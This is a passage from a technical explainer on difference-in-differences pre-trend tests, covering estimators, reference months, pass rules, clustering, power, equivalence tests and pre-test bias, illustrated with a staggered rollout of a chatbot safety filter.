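Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the shared coefficients by estimating a separate effect for each wave in each month:

effect(wave, month) = wave's change since its last month before launch − comparison group's change over the same months

If parallel trends is plausible only among similar customers, the evaluator gives more weight to comparison customers who resemble those in the wave. The evaluator can then average the effects of different waves at the same number of months from launch. Pre-launch coefficients use the same kind of subtraction, but for months in which neither group had the filter. In the example, wave 2's month −1 coefficient is correctly 0, regardless of the filter's effect on wave 1.

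Borusyak and colleagues instead predict what each treated customer's rate would have been without the filter. Using only untreated observations, they estimate a level for each customer and a level for each month that all customers share. The predicted rate for a treated month is the sum of the two, and the effect is the average difference between actual and predicted rates. For the pre-trend test, they run a separate regression, again on untreated observations only, that adds a coefficient for each of the last few months before launch and uses earlier months as the reference. An evaluator can replace those coefficients with terms for another suspected violation, such as a lasting shift in some customers' levels halfway through the data.

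The prediction method is precise because it uses every pre-launch month. In the paper's study of how Americans spent their 2008 tax rebates, confidence intervals from Sun and Abraham's alternative estimator were 2 to 3.5 times as long as the prediction method's. To use the prediction method, though, the evaluator has to assume that trends were parallel through all those months, not just the last one.

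*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, at different times. It applied both of these estimators and the conventional regression, and used the pre-adoption coefficients from each to test parallel trends.

Averaging across waves can still mislead. If wave 1's rate was drifting down before launch and wave 2's was drifting up, the average pre-launch coefficient could be zero. The waves included in the average also change from month to month. Suppose the data begin six months before wave 1's launch and wave 2 launches three months after wave 1. The coefficients for months −8 to −6 then come from wave 2 alone, and wave 1 enters the average at month −5, so a bend at that point may only reflect the addition of wave 1. Evaluators should therefore look at each wave's coefficients before averaging, or keep only waves that have data for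 every month in the plot.

Opposite drifts can also cancel out within a wave, for example between English-speaking customers and everyone else. The did package has a further test for such cases when evaluators control for customers' characteristics. According to its release notes, a change in version 4.0 of R made this test fail almost always when there was more than one pre-launch estimate. Version 2.5.0 of the package fixed the fault, so a failure reported from an older version may mean nothing.

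### The reference month and the misleading kink

In several popular packages, the points plotted before and after launch don't measure the same thing by default, so a break at launch can appear even when there is no effect. Roth (2024) showed this in *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods*, using simulated data with a single launch date, no effect and a steady drift. The conventional regression produced a nearly straight line, while the did package produced a kink at launch and did_imputation, the Stata command for Borusyak and colleagues' method, produced a jump.

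The useless filter from the first example, with wave 1's rate falling by 1.96 a month relative to wave 2's, shows where these shapes come from. If the drift goes back to month −3 and continues to month 3, just before wave 2's launch, the expected coefficients are:

| Month | Fixed reference (month 0) | did default | did_imputation default |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +5.88 | none | 0 (reference) |
| −2 | +3.92 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
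| −1 | +1.96 | −1.96 | −3.92 |
| 0 | 0 (reference) | −1.96 | −5.88 |
| 1 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −4.90 |
| 2 | −3.92 | −3.92 | −6.86 |
| 3 | −5.88 | −5.88 | −8.82 |

Before launch, `did` compares each month with the one just before it, so a steady drift gives the same value every time. After launch, it compares every month with month 0, so the drift accumulates. The plotted line is flat before launch and falls afterward, as it would if the filter had a growing benefit. The `did_imputation` command compares pre-launch months with the earliest month and post-launch months with the average of all pre-launch months. The line therefore jumps up from −5.88 to −4.90 at launch, whereas continued drift would have taken it down to −7.84. The jump grows with the number of pre-launch periods. In Roth's simulation, with 16 pre-launch periods and a drift of 0.5, the expected coefficient drops from 7.5 just before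 launch to 4.25 just after.

Each consecutive comparison estimates the effect the evaluator would have found if the launch had taken place that month. The did package's *Universal vs. Varying Base Period in Event Studies* recommends these comparisons when anticipation is the main worry. If customers' rates fall by 1 in month 0 because they know the filter is coming, consecutive comparisons show −1 in month 0 and zeros before it. With month 0 as a fixed reference, every earlier coefficient is +1, which is hard to interpret. But a long, steady drift is easier to see with the fixed reference.

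For an ordinary event-study plot, evaluators should therefore use a fixed reference month on both sides of launch. In the did package, the setting is `base_period = "universal"`. The Stata package csdid implements the same method. According to its guide *Base periods*, csdid now uses the fixed reference by default, whereas did and csdid version 1.82 default to comparing consecutive periods. The estimated effects after launch are the same under either setting.

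The prediction method has no such simple option. Roth suggests drawing the event-study plot with a method that treats the periods before and after launch alike, and reporting the effects from did_imputation separately. He also warns about two other packages, fect and did2s, which predict pre-launch rates from data that include those rates. With a single launch date, this multiplies every pre-launch coefficient by the untreated share of the sample. If 90% of customers receive the filter and 10% are held out, a real pre-trend appears at a tenth of its true size.

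### Three pass rules

Five pre-launch months besides the reference give five coefficients, and the evaluator needs a rule for turning them into one verdict. Under the common rule that none may be individually significant, each coefficient has a 95% chance of staying within its limits when trends are truly parallel. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one strays outside is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226.

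If the coefficients were independent, this rule would reject about 23% of sound comparisons, although the evaluator may believe the rate is 5%. Coefficients that share a reference month are correlated, and at the correlation of 0.5 calculated earlier for months −1 and 1, the false-alarm rate is about 18%. It would fall to 5% only if the coefficients were perfectly correlated. For normally distributed estimates, correlation never raises the rate above 23%.

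A joint test asks whether all the coefficients together are further from zero than chance would explain. The usual version is the Wald test, with the statistic

W = b′V⁻¹b,

where b is the list of coefficients and V is the matrix of their variances and covariances. If the coefficients are independent, W is simply the sum of their squares after dividing each by its standard error. For five coefficients, the test fails if W exceeds 11.07, which happens in 5% of large samples when trends are parallel.

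A simultaneous confidence band uses the same plot with wider intervals, which contain all the true values at once in 95% of samples. The test passes if the band includes zero in every pre-launch month. For five independent coefficients, the band extends 2.57 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Callaway and Sant'Anna compute the width with a bootstrap, a form of repeated resampling that accounts for correlations between the coefficients.

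The three rules can disagree, as these invented results show. All the coefficients are independent and have a standard error of 1.

| Five pre-launch coefficients | None individually significant | Joint test | Simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | Pass | Fail (W = 11.25) | Pass |
| 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | Pass (W = 6.25) | Pass |
| 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Fail | Pass (W = 9) | Fail |

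The joint test is better at detecting many small deviations, and the band is better at detecting a single large one. An evaluator can defend either if they chose it before seeing the coefficients. The individual rule is hard to defend with more than one coefficient, unless the evaluator reports its true false-alarm rate.

The test's result can also depend on the reference month. In the drifting example, the month −3 coefficient is 5.88 with a fixed reference and would almost certainly be significant if its standard error were 1. With consecutive comparisons, no coefficient is larger than 1.96, and each has only an even chance of being significant. A joint test of all the pre-launch coefficients gives the same result either way, because each set can be calculated from the other.

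Adding months to a joint test makes it less able to detect a given drift, so the did_imputation help file, quoted in the forum thread *How to perform the pre-trend test in did_imputation*, advises against using every available month unless the never-treated group is really large. A confidence band drawn over the whole plot is wider than a pre-trend test needs. In the did package's simulation, the band covered nine estimates, six of them after launch, and extended about 2.76 standard errors on each side of each estimate. An evaluator who wants a 5% false-alarm rate before launch should compute the band from the pre-launch coefficients alone.

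### Clustering at the level of the rollout

All three rules depend on the standard errors. By default, *att_gt* clusters by individual unit, so in a country-by-country rollout with one row per user, the evaluator has to set it to cluster by country.

Even a slight correlation between users in the same country can make standard errors clustered by user much too small. Suppose each country has 1,000 users, and the monthly changes of any two of them have a correlation of 0.003. The variance of the country's average change is then 1 + 999 × 0.003, or about 4, times what it would be with independent users, so the correct standard error is twice as large. An evaluator who clusters by user would treat a coefficient as significant when it is only 0.98 correct standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 33% of the time. With five independent coefficients, the individual rule would reject a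 sound comparison in about 86% of samples. The same mistake would make the confidence interval for the filter's effect half as wide as it should be.

The newer estimators also need many clusters. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) compared four estimators, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's and Sun and Abraham's, in simulations of a healthcare payment scheme that physician organisations in Hawaii joined in stages. The methods tended to perform poorly with few clusters and improved as the number grew.

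The joint test is especially demanding because it requires estimating 15 distinct variances and covariances for five coefficients. With only four countries, V has no inverse, so W can't be computed. csdid's *Pre-testing parallel trends* explains that the software then reports a missing statistic, which an evaluator should not record as a pass. With six or eight countries the software may produce a number, but relying on it would be unwise. It is better to test one quantity chosen in advance, such as the slope of the gap before launch, and to use critical values suited to a small number of clusters.

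## What size of pre-trend the test could have missed

Correct clustering keeps the false alarm rate near 5%, but the test can still miss a real difference in trends. How often it does depends on its power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Researchers often leave power out of their argument. *Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) reviews 51 difference-in-differences studies from two American medical journals. In 18 of them, researchers compared the groups' slopes before treatment and concluded that trends were parallel if the p-value was above 0.05.

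### Detecting a steady drift

Suppose wave 1's rate drifts relative to wave 2's by γ harmful replies per 10,000 conversations each month. The month −1 coefficient then has an expected size of γ. If its standard error is s,

power = Φ(γ/s − 1.96) + Φ(−γ/s − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With the filter example's standard error of 1, this gives:

| Drift per month | Chance that the test detects it | False effect in month 1 | False effect averaged over months 1 to 3 |
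|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 17% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.96 | 50% | 1.96 | 3.92 |
| 2.80 | 80% | 2.80 | 5.60 |

For 80% power, a common benchmark in planning studies, the drift has to be 2.80 a month instead of the original 1.96.

A drift that is hard to detect before launch can still badly distort the estimates after launch, as Roth shows with a symmetry argument. A steady drift shifts the month −1 and month 1 coefficients by the same amount in opposite directions. If both have the same standard error, they are equally likely to be significant. So if the test detects the drift half the time, a filter with no effect will also appear to have a significant effect half the time, which is ten times the 5% rate expected with a 95% confidence interval.

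Averaging over several months after launch makes this worse. The drift accumulates, so the average false effect over three months is twice the false effect in month 1. Averaging also reduces the standard error, to 0.82 if monthly errors are independent. With that standard error and a drift of 1.96, the estimated three-month effect of the useless filter would be statistically significant in more than 99% of samples.

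More months of pre-launch data help a great deal if the drift is steady. The month −2 coefficient has an expected size of 3.92 and the same standard error of 1, so including it raises the power from 50% to at least 97.5%. With six months of data, the slope of the gap has a standard error of 0.17, so a test of it has 80% power against a drift of 0.47 a month. Even that drift would bias the three-month average by 0.95. Roth cautions that distant months add little when only recent events determine who gets the treatment. In a study of COVID-19 cases, for instance, parallel trends before 2019 would be very weak evidence.

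The chance of detecting a drift also depends on its shape. If the monthly change in the gap doubles, from 0.98 between months −1 and 0 to 1.96 between months 0 and 1, the test detects the drift in only 17% of samples, but the false effect in month 1 is significant in half of all samples. If the change shrinks instead, from 3.92 to 1.96, the test detects the drift in about 98% of samples, and the false effect is the same size.

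### Rare incidents

Evaluators of safety measures often care most about outcomes that hardly ever happen, such as a reply that helps someone plan an attack. Suppose each wave has one million conversations a month and an expected 10 serious incidents. If incidents occur independently, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The month −1 coefficient combines four such counts, so its standard error is

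√(10 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 6.3 incidents per million.

For 80% power, the drift would have to be 2.80 × 6.3 = 17.7 per million a month, which is more than the baseline rate. If wave 1's expected incidents halved from 20 to 10 in the month before launch while wave 2's stayed at 10, the test would detect the drop in only about 29% of samples.

The smallest drift the test can reliably detect depends on the number of incidents. If each wave has n expected incidents a month, the drift that the test detects 80% of the time is about 5.6/√n of the baseline rate. In the original filter example, 800,000 conversations produce about 1,600 harmful replies, so the detectable drift is 14% of the baseline. Getting that down to 10% takes about 3,100 incidents per wave each month. At a rate of 10 incidents per million conversations, that requires more than 300 million conversations. Drift is harder to detect if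 incidents come in bursts. When every user who causes an incident causes four in the same month, the standard error doubles.

Using more months of data makes the test more powerful, but it can still miss a large drift. A test of the slope over six months would have 80% power against a drift of 3.0 per million a month, which would produce a false effect averaging 6.0 per million over the three months after launch, more than half the baseline rate. An evaluator can also test a more common outcome, such as all replies that a classifier flags. That test has more power, but it supports the comparison of serious incidents only if the same factors drive both outcomes. They may not, since a few determined users may cause most of the serious incidents but barely affect the total number of flagged replies.

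### Correlation between months

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated the kind of data used to study digital platforms. With 1,000 units, a joint test detected a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 63% of runs. When trends were truly parallel, the test rejected them in about 3% of runs. Over three periods after launch, a drift of 0.05 would produce an average false effect of 0.10, which is the top of the paper's illustrative range of 0.05 to 0.10 for the effect of changing a button or its wording.

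The simulations also show that serial correlation, the tendency of errors in one period to resemble those in the last, reduces the power to detect a treatment effect. With 500 units, the power to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations was 92% when errors were independent, 76% when consecutive errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 70% when the correlation was 0.7. How much power a pre-trend test loses depends on which months it compares.

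Suppose the errors in the monthly gap between the waves keep the same variance, but errors one month apart have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further month. Part of the error is then common to months −1 and 0 and cancels when they are compared, so the standard error of that comparison falls from 1 to 0.71. But the slope over six months becomes less precise, because a slow random swing can look like a drift. Its standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.20, and the drift that the test would detect with 80% power rises from 0.47 to 0.56.

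Evaluators can account for this when planning a study only if they know the correlation, and estimates of it from short series are poor. Ghose Chowdhury found that with five periods before treatment and a true correlation of 0.3, the usual estimate was about −0.12, and a standard correction raised it only to 0.13. In a case with 500 units, a true correlation of 0.5 and 30% of observations missing, a planner who used the uncorrected estimate would have expected 93% power to detect the treatment effect but got 58%. When good data on the correlation aren't available, Ghose Chowdhury advises calculating power for a range of values from 0 to 0.7.

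### Choosing which violations to test against

Power refers to a particular violation, so the evaluator has to decide which violations matter, and it helps to start from the decision that the evaluation will inform. Suppose the company will keep the filter if it prevents an average of 3 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations over the first three months. A drift of 1.5 a month would produce that estimate even if the filter did nothing, and the month −1 test would detect the drift only 32% of the time. The evaluator should then consider what could plausibly cause such a drift. If administrators were revising their instructions to the chatbot before launch, logs of those revisions may show whether the pace was steady, rising or falling.

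Using the estimated coefficient as the assumed violation would add no information, because power calculated at the observed estimate only restates the p-value, as Ghose Chowdhury points out for treatment effects.

Roth's pretrends package for R does the calculations with the study's own coefficients and covariance matrix. It can find the slope that the test would detect with a given probability, or calculate the power against any violation that the user specifies, including a curved one. It also reports two measures of how much the pre-launch data should change an evaluator's mind:

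- The Bayes factor is the probability of passing under the suspected drift divided by the probability of passing under parallel trends. For a drift of 1.96 it is 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, so a pass roughly halves the odds of that drift relative to no drift. For a drift of 1 it is 0.87, and a pass changes almost nothing.
- The likelihood ratio uses the estimate itself instead of just the verdict. An estimate of 1.5 passes the test, but it is 2.8 times as likely under a drift of 1.96 as under parallel trends. A sample can therefore pass and still be evidence for the drift.

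The Python package diff-diff offers similar power calculations. According to its *diff diff.PreTrendsPower* page, users can limit the violation to the last pre-launch period or enter their own pattern. They can also choose between a joint test and the rule that no coefficient may be individually significant. This choice should match the test the evaluator ran.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A power calculation shows what the usual test could have missed, but the test still passes more easily when the data are poor. An equivalence test reverses this. It starts from the hypothesis that the pre-trend is at least as large as a chosen margin δ, and passes only if the data reject that hypothesis:

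null hypothesis: |pre-trend| ≥ δ
alternative: |pre-trend| < δ

The simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one against a pre-trend of +δ or more and one against −δ or less. At the 5% level, it passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ, which means the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors inside each bound. If the true pre-trend is as large as δ in either direction, the test passes at most 5% of the time. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026) recommends the same approach for experiments because it can distinguish evidence that an effect is negligible from a lack of evidence.

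These invented results for the month −1 coefficient show how the verdicts can differ:

| Estimate | Standard error | Usual test | Equivalence test, margin 1 | Smallest margin that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Pass | Fail | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 1 | Pass | Fail | 3.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | Pass | Pass | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | Fail | Pass | 0.28 |
| 1.96 | 0.34 | Fail | Fail | 2.52 |

The fourth row shows a common problem with very large samples. The usual test rejects the comparison because of a drift of about 0.2, which may be too small to matter, but the equivalence test passes it.

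With a standard error of 1, two one-sided tests can never pass at a margin of 1, because the 90% interval extends 1.645 on each side of the estimate. An estimate of exactly zero would pass only if the standard error were below 0.61. For the tests to pass 80% of the time when there is no drift, the standard error has to be about 0.34. In the filter example, that would require almost 7 million independent conversations per wave each month instead of 800,000.

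Dette and Schumann (2023) use a more powerful test in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*. They calculate the threshold that the estimate's absolute value would fall below in only 5% of samples if the true pre-trend equalled the margin. The test passes if the actual estimate's absolute value is below that threshold. If the margin and the standard error are both 1, the estimate must be within about 0.10 of zero, which would happen in only 8% of samples even if trends were exactly parallel. With the same margin and a standard error of 0.34, the two methods give practically the same result.

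When there are several pre-launch coefficients, Dette and Schumann offer three ways to measure their overall size: the largest absolute value, the average, and the root mean square (the square root of the average squared coefficient). For the drifting filter's three pre-launch coefficients of 5.88, 3.92 and 1.96, these are 5.88, 3.92 and 4.23. The average is the easiest to test precisely, but deviations in opposite directions cancel, so it is suitable only if the evaluator can assume they all have the same sign. For the largest value, Dette and Schumann recommend a version of the test that resamples whole clusters, because a simpler one passed too often when errors were strongly correlated over time. *EquiTrends*, by Bos, provides the tests as an R package.

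A margin for these coefficients sets a tighter limit on the monthly drift. The month −3 coefficient contains three months of drift, so limiting the largest coefficient to 1 limits a steady drift to 0.33 a month. In Dette and Schumann's simulations, all the tests also became harder to pass as the number of pre-launch periods grew.

### Setting the margin in terms of the effect

Few evaluators could say what slope is negligible. Bilinski and Hatfield get round this by asking how much the pre-trend would change the estimated effect. The procedure has four steps:

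1. Estimate the effect on the assumption that trends are parallel.
2. Estimate it again with a model that allows a steady difference in trends, using only the pre-launch months to estimate the slope.
3. Calculate the difference between the two estimates and its standard error, allowing for the fact that both come from the same data.
4. Pass the comparison if the confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

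Their method measures the effect against the average of all pre-launch periods, so the difference between the two estimates equals the estimated slope times half the total number of periods. With six months before launch and three after, a drift of 0.47 a month changes the estimated effect by 4.5 × 0.47, or 2.1. If month 0 alone were the baseline, the same drift would change the estimate by only 0.95, because it would have fewer months to build up.

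An evaluator who is worried only about drift that makes the filter look better than it is can use a one-sided test, which Bilinski and Hatfield call a non-inferiority test. It rules out drift in that direction alone and is easier to pass than a two-sided test. Their simulations had 20 periods before treatment and 5 after. When trends were parallel, the one-sided test passed in 88% of samples with a margin equal to the effect that the study had 80% power to detect, and in 12% with a margin a fifth as large. The filter has a shorter series, with six months before launch and three after. With the margin again equal to the effect detectable with 80% power, the one-sided test would pass 58% of the time and the two-sided test 16%.

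Bilinski and Hatfield suggest basing the margin on effects from earlier studies or on a fraction of the effect the study could detect. A company can also derive the margin from its decision about whether to keep the filter. If it expects the filter to prevent 5 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations and would keep the filter for any reduction above 3, it can tolerate a bias of up to 2. Evaluators who can't defend a single number can report the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the estimates and let readers judge which biases the interval rules out.

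Bilinski and Hatfield applied their test to a 2010 American rule that let young adults stay on a parent's health insurance until 26. The original study had found no significant differences in earlier trends, and estimated that coverage through a parent's plan rose by 7.0 percentage points. Bilinski and Hatfield took margins of 2.1 and 5.3 points from effects in previous research. Coverage through a parent's plan failed the test even at 5.3 points, so they could not rule out that a difference in trends accounted for 5.3 points of the rise. The four other kinds of coverage passed at 5.3, but only individually bought insurance passed the two-sided test at 2.1. Their main model left out a control for unemployment, and without it the usual test also found a significant pre-trend in coverage through a parent's plan, so the switch to an equivalence test does not explain all of the disagreement with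 the original study.

### Police protection in Buenos Aires

Dette and Schumann suggest another way to avoid choosing a margin, which is to report the smallest one that would pass and compare it with the estimated effect. They illustrate this with Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of policing and crime. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish institution in Buenos Aires in 1994, the police gave extra protection to 37 of the 876 city blocks in the data. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no evidence that trends had differed before the attack, and estimated that protection reduced car thefts by 0.058 to 0.081 per block each month.

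The smallest passing margins ranged from 0.086 to 0.156, depending on the test and how many earlier months it covered. All exceeded the largest estimated effect. The data therefore could not rule out earlier differences in trends big enough to explain the whole reduction in thefts, and Dette and Schumann question whether the police had any effect.

That conclusion needs some care because a large passing margin can come from either a real pre-trend or imprecise data, and with only 37 protected blocks, imprecision is a serious possibility. The comparison also assumes that a violation of the same size would have occurred after the attack. However, Donohue and colleagues had already given independent reason for doubt when they found that trends did not look parallel in more detailed data, and that protecting some blocks had affected others.

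### What happens after launch

Roth and colleagues regard equivalence tests as an improvement, because they limit the chance of missing a large pre-trend. But they point out that a pass doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval for the treatment effect, and that the tests don't make clear what to do after a failure. Bilinski and Hatfield advise reconsidering the design, the comparison group or the model in that case.

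An equivalence test is stricter than the usual test about the months before launch, but it provides no more information about the months after, so it also needs an assumption that links the two periods. Bilinski and Hatfield's version extends the estimated slope beyond launch, so a change in the drift at launch would invalidate the result. The preliminary test in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* estimates the average severity of the violations before launch and passes if the estimate is below a chosen level. This rule doesn't allow for sampling error, so it is reliable only if the true severity is well above or below that level.

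With enough conversations, the company that gave customers a useless filter after a run of bad luck would pass an equivalence test for pre-trends at any margin, but its estimate of the filter's effect would still be off by 4.

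## How reporting only after a pass changes the estimate

If a company publishes an evaluation only when it passes the pre-trend test, readers see only the estimates from samples that passed, and those samples aren't typical. Pre-test bias is the extra error that this selection adds to the average estimate. The test doesn't change the difference-in-differences estimate for any given rollout.

The drifting filter example shows where the error comes from. The filter has no effect, but wave 1's rate falls by 1.96 a month relative to wave 2's. The month −1 and month 1 coefficients have standard errors of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The pre-trend test passes in half of all samples.

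### What the passing samples have in common

The month −1 coefficient is the gap between the waves in month −1 minus the gap in month 0. Its expected value, 1.96, equals the threshold, so a sample passes when chance makes the coefficient smaller than expected. This happens when the gap in month −1 is too low, the gap in month 0 is too high, or both. If the monthly errors are independent and equally variable, each month's error accounts for half of the shortfall on average.

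| Month | Average gap, all samples | Average gap, passing samples | Coefficient, all samples | Coefficient, passing samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.04 | −0.44 | +1.96 | +1.16 |
| 0 | −2.00 | −1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.96 | −3.96 | −1.96 | −2.36 |

Selecting samples that pass doesn't change the average gap in month 1, but it does change the month 1 coefficient, because the evaluator gets it by subtracting the month 0 gap from the month 1 gap. In the passing samples, wave 1 tends to have a high rate by chance just before launch, so the fall after launch looks larger.

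The event-study plot also changes shape. Its three points lie on a straight line when averaged over all samples, but when only the passing samples are averaged, the line drops by 1.16 in the month before launch and by 2.36 in the month after. A reader who looks for a break at the launch date will therefore tend to find one, even though the filter has no effect.

### Roth's formula

Roth derives the size of this error for any test based on the pre-launch coefficients. With one coefficient on each side of the launch, the result is

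average estimate after a pass = true effect + bias from the trend + k × (pre-launch mean after a pass − pre-launch mean),

where

k = covariance of the two coefficients / variance of the pre-launch coefficient.

The last term of the first equation is the pre-test bias. To derive it, split the month 1 coefficient into a part that moves with the month −1 coefficient and a remainder:

remainder = month 1 coefficient − k × month −1 coefficient

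This choice of k makes the remainder uncorrelated with the month −1 coefficient. If the two coefficients are jointly normal, as they approximately are in large samples, the remainder is also independent of the month −1 coefficient, so selecting samples by the test result doesn't change the remainder's average. Selection changes only the average of k times the month −1 coefficient, and taking averages of both parts gives the formula.

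In the example, k is 0.5. The test passes when the month −1 coefficient lies between −1.96 and +1.96. The upper limit is at the centre of the coefficient's distribution and the lower limit is almost four standard errors below it, so the passing samples are essentially the lower half of a bell curve. The average of that half is √(2/π), or 0.80, standard errors below the centre, which gives 1.96 − 0.80 = 1.16. The average estimate after a pass is therefore

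0 − 1.96 + 0.5 × (1.16 − 1.96) = −2.36.

If trends are parallel, the usual two-sided test adds no bias. It discards samples with large positive and large negative pre-launch coefficients equally often, so the mean coefficient stays at zero. A one-sided test does add bias, because it discards samples from only one side. Suppose an evaluator worries only about drift that makes the filter look more effective than it is, and fails a sample only if the month −1 coefficient is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. With parallel trends, the average estimate after a pass is then −0.05, which wrongly suggests a slight benefit.

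With several pre-launch coefficients, k becomes a list of weights calculated from all the variances and covariances. If there is a single launch date and the monthly errors are independent and have equal variance, each of five pre-launch coefficients has a weight of one sixth. The pre-test bias is then one sixth of the sum of the five shifts.

### False positives

The share of false positives follows from the same correlation. In the drifting example, the useless filter appears to have a significant benefit when the month 1 coefficient falls below its expected value, and the test passes when the month −1 coefficient falls below its own. Two normal errors with correlation r are both below average with probability

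1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π,

which is one third when r is 0.5. Half of all samples pass, so the false-positive rate among them is (1/3)/(1/2), or two thirds. Without the test it would be one half. The 95% confidence interval contains the true effect in only a third of the passing samples.

Other rates of drift give these results:

| Drift per month | Samples that pass | Expected estimate, all samples | Expected estimate, after a pass | False positives, all samples | False positives, after a pass |
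|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 92% | −0.50 | −0.56 | 8% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 83% | −1.00 | −1.15 | 17% | 20% |
| 1.96 | 50% | −1.96 | −2.36 | 50% | 67% |
| 2.80 | 20% | −2.80 | −3.50 | 80% | 96% |

Most of the error in every row comes from the drift itself. The pre-test bias adds between an eighth and a quarter to it.

The percentages after a pass can also make the rule look worse than it is, because they leave out the evaluations that the company shelved. With a drift of 1.96, reporting every result would produce about 50 false claims of success in 100 repetitions of the rollout. Reporting only after a pass would produce 33 among the 50 evaluations published. The rule reduces the number of false claims, but it gives readers more reason to distrust each published evaluation, while the "passed" label probably makes them trust it more.

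### When a pass makes the bias worse

Roth proves that a pass makes the bias worse when two conditions hold. First, the expected pre-launch coefficients must all lie on one side of zero and the expected post-launch coefficient on the other. Any steady drift satisfies this, as does one that speeds up or slows down without reversing. Second, all the coefficients must have the same variance, and every pair must have the same positive covariance. This holds automatically with one launch date and independent, equally variable monthly errors, because every coefficient subtracts the same month 0 gap. The proof assumes that a pass means no pre-launch coefficient is individually significant.

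A temporary spike violates the condition on the drift. Suppose the waves normally move in parallel, but in month 0 wave 1's expected rate is 1.96 too high, and the company launches the filter because of it. The expected coefficients for months −1 and 1 are both −1.96, since the evaluator subtracts the same inflated gap from each. The test again passes in half of all samples, but this time the passing samples are the ones in which chance made the spike look smaller, which also reduces the error in month 1. The expected estimate after a pass is −1.56 instead of −1.96, and the false-positive rate falls from one half to one third.

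The same test, with the same power, can increase or reduce the error depending on why the waves diverged. Roth mentions the dip in earnings that often precedes job training as a case where it would be wrong to assume a one-directional trend. That assumption would also be wrong for safety measures that companies introduce after a bad month, but not for a gradual improvement among keen administrators.

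The value of k also depends on how errors are correlated across months. If errors one month apart have correlation c, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional month, k is (1 − c)/2. It falls from 0.5 when errors are independent to 0.25 when c is 0.5, and approaches zero as c approaches 1, when shocks hardly fade. A shock in month 0 that lasts into month 1 mostly cancels when the evaluator subtracts month 0 from month 1, so selecting on it adds little bias.

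### Estimates that agree on the wrong answer

Selection also reduces the spread of the estimates. Roth's formula for the variance has the same structure as the one for the mean:

variance after a pass = usual variance + k² × (pre-launch variance after a pass − usual pre-launch variance)

The term in brackets can't be positive if the passing region is convex, meaning that any point between two passing results also passes. The usual individual and joint tests all have convex passing regions. In the drifting example, the variance of the month −1 coefficient falls from 1 to 0.36, so the variance of the month 1 coefficient falls from 1 to 0.84. The published estimates vary less, even though their average is further from the truth.

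Software still reports a standard error of 1, which describes all samples, although the standard deviation among the passing ones is 0.92. When trends are parallel, this discrepancy is harmless and makes intervals slightly too wide. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018), an early version of Roth's paper, noted that standard errors may be conservative in this case. With the filter's numbers and no drift, a 95% interval contains the true effect in 95.7% of passing samples.

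### Twelve published studies

To find out how much this matters in practice, Roth tried to recover the numbers behind the event-study plots in the 70 papers that had them. For 43 papers, the data were unavailable or the code gave different results. Nine more reported no standard errors, three didn't measure their coefficients against a pre-launch period, and three made no causal claim, which left 12 papers.

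All 12 papers plotted a separate confidence interval for each coefficient, but only five directly discussed whether individual coefficients were significant, and only one reported a joint test. None discussed how large a pre-trend the data could rule out. Three were published with at least one significant pre-launch coefficient, so journals don't apply a strict pass rule.

Roth then simulated each study using its number of periods and its estimated variances and covariances. He added a steady drift that the study's test would detect half the time, and calculated how the estimates would behave in all samples and in those with no significant pre-launch coefficient. The medians below are calculated from his results for the 12 studies. Extra bias is the pre-test bias as a percentage of the bias from the drift.

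| Result with a drift that the test detects half the time | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives for the average effect, all samples | 9% | 45% | 76% |
| False positives for the average effect, after a pass | 9% | 43% | 87% |
| Extra bias in the first period's effect | −29% | 51% | 103% |
| Extra bias in the average effect | −25% | 12% | 48% |

In the worst case, a nominal 95% interval for the average effect contained the truth in only 24% of all samples, before any selection on the pre-trend test. Among the samples from the same study that passed the test, coverage was 13%. With a steeper drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, the extra bias rose to as much as 120% for the first period and 64% for the average.

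The medians are less alarming than the extremes. Reporting only after a pass raised the false-positive rate in nine studies, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one, and the mean across the 12 rose from 42% to 46%. Evaluators who worry about drift should therefore worry mainly about the initial 42%, which is present even without pre-testing.

The percentage increase in bias can also be misleading. In the study where the first-period bias more than doubled, Roth's *Online Appendix for “Pre-test with Caution”* (2021) reports a false-positive rate for that period of 7% in all samples and 9% after a pass. The rate rose little because the drift had produced only a small bias by then. The bias in the same study's average effect rose by only 30%, but the false-positive rate for that effect rose from 49% to 75% because the accumulated drift was already large compared with the standard error.

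Averaging over more months makes the pre-test bias smaller relative to the bias from the drift, because the drift keeps accumulating while the chance error in month 0 stays the same size. For the useless filter, the expected average effect over months 1 to 3 is −3.92 across all samples and −4.32 among samples that pass. The pre-test bias is still 0.40, but that is now 10% of the bias from the drift instead of 20%.

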